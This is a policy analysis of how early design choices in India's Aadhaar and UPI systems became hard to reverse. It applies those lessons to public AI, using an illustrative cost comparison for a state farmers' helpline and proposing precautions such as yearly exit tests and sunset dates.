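SFLC.in's *DPI*, a critique by an Indian digital rights group, objects to closed code and a lack of public consultation, as do Trikanad and colleagues. The group sees no plan to stop AI from adding to the exclusion people already face when an Aadhaar check fails. It wants officials to find out what people without reliable internet access need, and whether AI can provide it, before putting AI into public services.

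MahaVISTAAR partly meets that demand, because its builders noticed that few farmers were using the app and switched to ordinary phone calls. The service gets 10,000 queries a day, but that figure measures only how much farmers use it. Menezes did not say how many got a correct answer, or what happened to those who didn't.

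## How far the lessons carry over to AI

India is planning AI helplines and buying computing power while still trying to change decisions it made years ago about identity and payments. There have been attempts to change each of the seven early choices below, but as of early December 2026, none has fully succeeded.

| Early choice | Kind of lock-in | Did anyone try to reverse it? | Who had the power? | What did it cost? | What could nobody undo? |
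|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One identity number for all services | Data and rules | In part. UIDAI offers substitute numbers, but most services still use the real one | Parliament and the ministries | No published estimate | Fingerprints and copies of the number |
| Enrolment before a law | Rules and data | Yes. The Supreme Court narrowed private use in 2018, and Parliament restored much of it | The court, then Parliament | No estimate for India; £2.6 million to close Britain's much smaller scheme | Years of collecting fingerprints without a statute |
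| Fingerprint checks for rations | Rules | Yes. Jharkhand stopped deducting grain in 2017 and resumed in 2018 | Central government, states and dealers | No published estimate | Missed meals and lost wages |
| Consent to data sharing | Data | In part. Regulators punished Airtel, and customers can revoke consent | Customers, regulators and Parliament | ₹75 million in fines in the Airtel case | Copies that companies already hold |
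| One operator for UPI | Technology and markets | Yes. The Reserve Bank invited rivals in 2020 but licensed none | The Reserve Bank | No estimate; 703 participants would have to connect to a second switch | Years in which a rival could have gained experience |
| No merchant fee | Rules and markets | Yes. Parliament allowed a fee in August 2026, but shops still pay nothing | Parliament and ministers | Up to ₹252 billion a year moved onto shops | The expectation that UPI is free |
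| No limit on the size of apps | Markets | Yes. NPCI announced a 30% cap in 2020 and has postponed it twice | NPCI | No published estimate | The users whom the two largest apps have signed up |

### What so few cases can show

Six of the seven rows concern Aadhaar or UPI, so the rows are not seven independent pieces of evidence. Hundreds of millions of people use these two systems, which makes them well known and also makes their early choices harder to reverse. Studying only large systems therefore overstates how much lock-in there is in general.

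Several of India's newer systems have had the opposite problem. Outlook Business' *Why India’s Digital Infrastructure Struggles Beyond UPI and Aadhaar* describes a Bengaluru grocer who joined the Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC), a public network for online shopping, in 2022. His orders rose to about a dozen a day, then fell until they were hardly worth the trouble. Across the network, orders dropped sharply as the discounts that had attracted customers shrank. Few shops would suffer if the government redesigned ONDC. UPI was luckier, because the government withdrew most of the country's banknotes a few months after its launch.

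The seven cases can still show how an early choice becomes difficult to reverse, because laws, court records and official figures document the steps. They also show that amending a law or publishing a deadline may change nothing in practice. They can't show how often early choices become difficult to reverse, or what would have happened if India had chosen differently. For public AI, the low demand for India's subsidised chips suggests that governments should worry about low use as well as lock-in.

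### The argument from the older systems

The argument that governments should learn from these systems when they build public AI has four steps:

1. Early choices in identity, payments and data exchange became hard to change.
2. They hardened because other services came to depend on them, users wanted to be where other users were, organisations collected data that nobody could take back, and nobody had secured a lasting source of revenue.
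3. Public AI has the same causes.
4. Governments should therefore take the same precautions.

Two recent papers reach similar conclusions from general theory. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues that AI infrastructure may produce increasing returns and lock-in, and that governments should evaluate it before they depend on it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) attributes lock-in to coordination, sunk costs and organisational routines more than to technical superiority, and adds that early decisions may leave "foundational imprints" in later models. The older systems provide documented cases to support this theory, but only if lock-in has the same causes in AI.

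### The best case for public AI

The case for treating AI as public infrastructure begins with the fact that publishing a model is not enough to make it usable. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can download an open model's parameters, but somebody must pay for the chips that run it, adapt it to local languages and keep it available. The paper calls for public money to fund this work as well as training, and for institutions that answer to the public to carry it out.

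Private companies also offer free access, but they can withdraw it. Tan and colleagues cite Alibaba's decision in April 2026 to end free access to its coding assistant, and reports that Llama 4 would be the last of Meta's open model family. They argue that governments already spend money on AI, so the main question is what the public gets in return. Their best evidence that public support works is LAION, a non-profit that trained its models on public supercomputers. One of its audio models had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026, more than twice as many as one of Meta's popular Llama models.

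India has its own precedent in telephone exchanges. Iyer recalls in Policy Circle that imported exchanges were expensive in the 1980s and unsuited to Indian villages. The government gave a public laboratory, C-DOT, a small budget and a firm deadline to design a better one. C-DOT produced a cheap modular switch and passed the technology to several manufacturers, so India did not depend on a single supplier and competition lowered prices.

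A public AI system can also be small. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, recommends that officials decide exactly what a service must do and whether it needs AI, and then choose the smallest model that does the job. It also recommends that departments share public systems instead of each building their own.

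These are good reasons to spend public money on computing and local languages, but they don't show that governments will spend it well. Tan and colleagues answer the charge of inefficiency by citing GPS, the internet and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Those examples are all successes, so they have the same selection problem as Aadhaar and UPI. Europe's record in AI is less encouraging. Tan and colleagues write that national projects split public computing into shares too small to train a leading model. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, now has more than 10 million GPU-hours, slightly more than India had approved for 237 projects by August. The researchers call the quality of its early models "unremarkable" compared with the best open ones.

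### Does AI have the same causes of lock-in?

An Indian keeps the same identity number for life, but an organisation that uses a commercial AI model must replace that model regularly. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) put the interval at about 12 months for the products of their employer, the software company Verint. (An LLM, or large language model, is an AI model that generates text.) Requests to the old model fail once the provider shuts it down, so customers can't postpone the change.

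Even so, customers rarely change providers. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public software on the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved applications off models withdrawn by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Where programmers named the new model, only 8% had switched providers. Programmers whose applications had broken were no more likely to switch than the rest. Programmers may have stayed because they were satisfied, so the low switching rate doesn't prove harmful lock-in. But an estimated 82% of the moves to a new model came after the shutdown date, which suggests that few programmers had prepared for a change.

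Each of the 1,000 traders stayed with a worse app because the others used it, but a farmer who asks an AI model about cotton pests gets the same answer whether or not her neighbours use that model. Without that network effect, a ministry can switch models on its own, so its main task is to keep switching easy.

Early choices could still persist in later models, as the idea of foundational imprints suggests, but the evidence is thin. *Why do we need social singularity?* gives the example of some Chinese models refusing politically sensitive questions. China's current content rules alone could explain those refusals.

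**Computing power.** Another million people can use UPI's message format without leaving less of it for anyone else, but an hour on a chip is gone once it passes, whether or not anyone uses it. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) describes AI models and the computing used to train them as rival in production but not in inference, meaning that training uses up a scarce resource but answering questions doesn't. That is true of a model's parameters, which anyone can copy, but not of the chips that run it. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) is more realistic because it recognises that each answer takes energy and computing time, and it proposes budgets and rules on priority.

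Missing revenue is a bigger problem in AI than in payments. *How DPI Determines the Shape of Sovereign AI*, an article by the consulting firm Mondato, contrasts identity and payment systems, which become more cost-efficient as they grow, with AI infrastructure, whose costs keep rising. Indian banks have absorbed most of UPI's costs for nearly seven years, but an equally popular free AI service would need more chips as its use grew, and its operator might have no other business to pay for them. But a bad decision about who gets chips is easier to correct, because it lasts only as long as the contract.

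**Interfaces.** UPI has one message format that every bank and app must use. AI has no standard as settled. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. When the teams started in 2023, models were only beginning to request outside data on their own, so the teams wrote separate software to decide when a question needed a weather forecast. They now expect newer models to make that software obsolete. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a common way for models to reach outside data, is gaining users, but another standard may replace it.

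A government that made one AI interface compulsory now might choose the wrong one. But while it waits, each service must connect separately to every data source it uses.

Dependence on foreign chips and AI models is worse than any dependence in UPI, because the people who could end it are outside India. When the government wanted to allow a UPI fee, India's Parliament amended the payments law within days, but it has no similar power over the price of Nvidia's chips or when an American company retires a model. Open Future's *Webinar on Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026) reports the researcher Mila T. Samdub's view that India, by aligning itself with the US coalition Pax Silica, had in effect traded infrastructure dependencies for policy coordination.

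**Data and records of use.** The comparison between digital public infrastructure and public AI is strongest here, because both collect records that nobody can reliably take back. A farmer who phones a helpline leaves a recording of her voice, and Kenya's 2018 law classed voice as a biometric, like a fingerprint. The Digital Impact Alliance, cited by Mondato, says people with little digital experience sometimes reveal personal details by accident when they use Bhashini, India's public language service.

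Tan and colleagues explain that companies improve their models with records of users' questions and corrections but seldom share them. A provider with many customers can therefore learn faster than a newcomer. This is the closest AI models come to a network effect, but it is weaker than the one in payments because a ministry can keep its own copy of the records and give it to a rival provider.

### A ministry builds a farmers' helpline

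Suppose a state agriculture ministry wants a telephone helpline that answers 10,000 questions a day, as MahaVISTAAR does. Collis and colleagues trace a similar call from a Kenyan bean farmer who asks in Swahili when to plant. One model turns her speech into text, and another translates it into English. The system detects that the question needs a weather forecast and requests one. A language model then combines the forecast with planting advice from a library of checked documents. The system translates the answer and reads it aloud, and she hears it five to eight seconds after she stops speaking.

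Each call needs at least four model requests, so the ministry has more than one model to replace. But much of the work goes into the library. Most of the Kenyan and Bihari teams used dozens of sources or more than a hundred, and their staff had to check the material by hand. The ministry should own that library whichever model it chooses. It has three main options:

- **One closed interface.** The ministry uses one company's models and stores its documents and call records in that company's system. This is the quickest option to build.
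- **A replaceable interface.** The ministry uses a company's models through its own connecting software. It keeps the documents and call records itself, along with a set of test questions that has answers approved by agricultural experts.
- **A self-hosted open model.** The ministry keeps the same records and tests but rents chips and runs a model whose parameters anyone can download.

The illustrative figures below assume that a company charges ₹1 per call for all model requests, which comes to ₹3.65 million a year. An engineer costs ₹300,000 a month, and an expert-approved test question costs ₹1,000. For the self-hosted model, the ministry rents four chips at ₹115 an hour each and employs two more engineers. All totals are in millions of rupees and cover five years.

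| | Closed interface | Replaceable interface | Self-hosted open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work at the start | 0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| New test questions | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Running the service | 18.3 | 18.3 | 56.1 |
| Leaving the provider or model once | 8.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| **Total with one departure** | **26.6** | **25.2** | **64.8** |
| **Total with no departure** | **18.3** | **24.0** | **63.6** |

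To leave the closed interface, the ministry would need ten months of engineering (₹3.0 million), 2,000 test questions (₹2.0 million), a rebuilt document library (₹1.5 million) and six months of running the old and new services together (₹1.8 million). With the replaceable interface, it would already have the questions and the library, and would need two months of engineering, ₹300,000 for experts to mark the new model's answers, and one month of running both services.

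The replaceable interface adds ₹5.7 million in costs and saves ₹7.1 million if the ministry leaves its provider, so on cost alone it is worth having only if the chance of leaving within five years is above 80%. A ministry that is confident in its provider could reasonably choose the closed interface for a short trial. But the calculation leaves out that the ministry has to change models roughly once a year, even with the same provider, and needs to know whether each new model gives good advice. It also leaves out the stronger position that a replaceable interface gives the ministry in price negotiations.

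Self-hosting costs more than twice as much at this size, mainly because of the engineers. It would match the price of the replaceable interface at about 32,000 questions a day, if the same four chips could handle them. A ministry might still prefer self-hosting for calls it can't send to a company, or because nobody can withdraw the model. This doesn't remove the dependence on foreign chip designers.

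Verint's experience suggests that a modest test set is enough to make changing models manageable. Casey and colleagues had to replace the model behind a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They compared 11 candidates using public test questions and 51 of their own, and three people marked a sample of the answers to check how reliable the automatic marking was. Their main choice was an open model that was more accurate, cheaper and faster than the old one. The instructions written for the old model needed little rewriting to work well with the new ones.

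A farmers' helpline would need harder tests that start from recorded speech. Collis and colleagues describe a case in which the software confused a Hindi speaker's word for "mushroom" with the word for "mosquitoes", which led to an irrelevant answer. A test that began with correctly typed questions would have missed this error.

The ministry should also avoid training a provider's model further on its own material unless the benefit is large. In Kim's data, the median move to a new model took six added lines of code for an application that only sent instructions to a model, and 155 for one that also searched a document library, as the helpline would. It took nearly 700 for one built on a specially trained model, because the training was lost with the old model. Lines of code are a rough measure of effort, but the difference is large.

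### Precautions and what they cost

Precautions drawn from the older systems are justified in AI only where the cause of lock-in is the same. Several carry over because other services will come to depend on public AI, records will accumulate, and public AI may lack revenue.

The ministry should run an exit test once a year, answering some of its real calls with a different provider's model for a week and publishing how well that model did. In the helpline example, new test questions, expert marking and a week of running both models would cost about ₹900,000 a year, a quarter of the running cost. Owning connecting software isn't enough. Kim found that 70% of moves came after the shutdown date even where such software was already in place, and that projects prepared no better for a second retirement than for their first. An official therefore needs to schedule the test and answer for the result.

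The ministry should also ask for a year's notice before a provider retires a model. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services, 13% of the moves away from it came too late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice. A provider might charge more for longer notice, though Kim argues that it costs providers little. Without warning, failures can go unnoticed. After one dog-breed application lost its model, it told every user that their dog was a golden retriever. A helpline that failed this way could confidently give every farmer the same advice, whatever they asked.

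The helpline could delete the recording of a call as soon as it has the text, because a caller cannot replace her voice if someone copies it. This would slow progress in local languages, since developers need recordings of ordinary speech to improve the software. The ministry could instead pay volunteers to record themselves and keep farmers' calls out of the collection.

Some rules should have sunset dates because rules can outlast the reasons for them. If a state requires farmers to use the helpline to claim a subsidy, that requirement should end after three years unless the legislature renews it. NPCI has repeatedly postponed the cap on UPI apps, which shows why the body that runs a service shouldn't be able to move the date. Sunset dates make planning harder and can raise prices. A chip supplier that needs ₹115 an hour over five years might ask for up to ₹192 an hour over three if it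 had to recover the same total and could not use the chips afterwards.

India's government both funds AI developers and decides who gets its chip time, much as Brazil's central bank both operates and regulates Pix. An independent office that could inspect logs, order tests and hear complaints would make it easier to correct the government's mistakes. Ten staff at ₹300,000 a month each would cost ₹36 million a year, about ten times the helpline's running cost, so the office would have to cover many services. It would also slow some urgent decisions.

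Users need some influence as well. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that public computing programmes in the United States and Europe now operate on a large scale but remain far from letting their users govern them. Giving researchers and farmers' groups seats on an allocation committee would cost little, although members with their own projects would have conflicts of interest.

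Before the helpline opens, the ministry should publish a funding plan that sets out what each call costs, how many calls the ministry can afford and who will pay if demand exceeds that number. At ₹1 a call, 10,000 calls a day would cost ₹3.65 million a year, and a million a day would cost ₹365 million. Ravindran and colleagues want officials to check costs before expanding a service, and cite a finding that 56% of organisations skip a full cost assessment before taking on large AI workloads.

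If the ministry set a spending limit that covered 50,000 calls a day and a pest outbreak produced 80,000, then 30,000 farmers would have to wait or get a recorded message. The ministry could set money aside for such days or charge companies that build on the service. Brazil's experience with Pix suggests that charging businesses from the start is easier than introducing a fee after years of free use.

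**Limits on share.** This precaution has the weakest basis in AI, because farmers gain little from using the same model as other farmers. UPI's experience is therefore not a good reason to cap the market share of chatbots that people choose for themselves. A state's own services are different because, if one provider supplies all of them, a price rise or a retired model affects every department at once. The state could bar any provider from supplying more than half of these services.

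A state that caps each AI provider's share of its business would need to set the cap before any provider exceeded it. Business Standard reports that NPCI might raise its 30% cap on each app's share of UPI transactions, but even a 40% cap would require PhonePe to give up about five percentage points. An early cap avoids forcing a provider to shrink, but it costs the state money from the start. If a single provider would offer a 10% discount for all of the state's business, a state with a ₹100 million annual bill would give up ₹10 million a year by using two.
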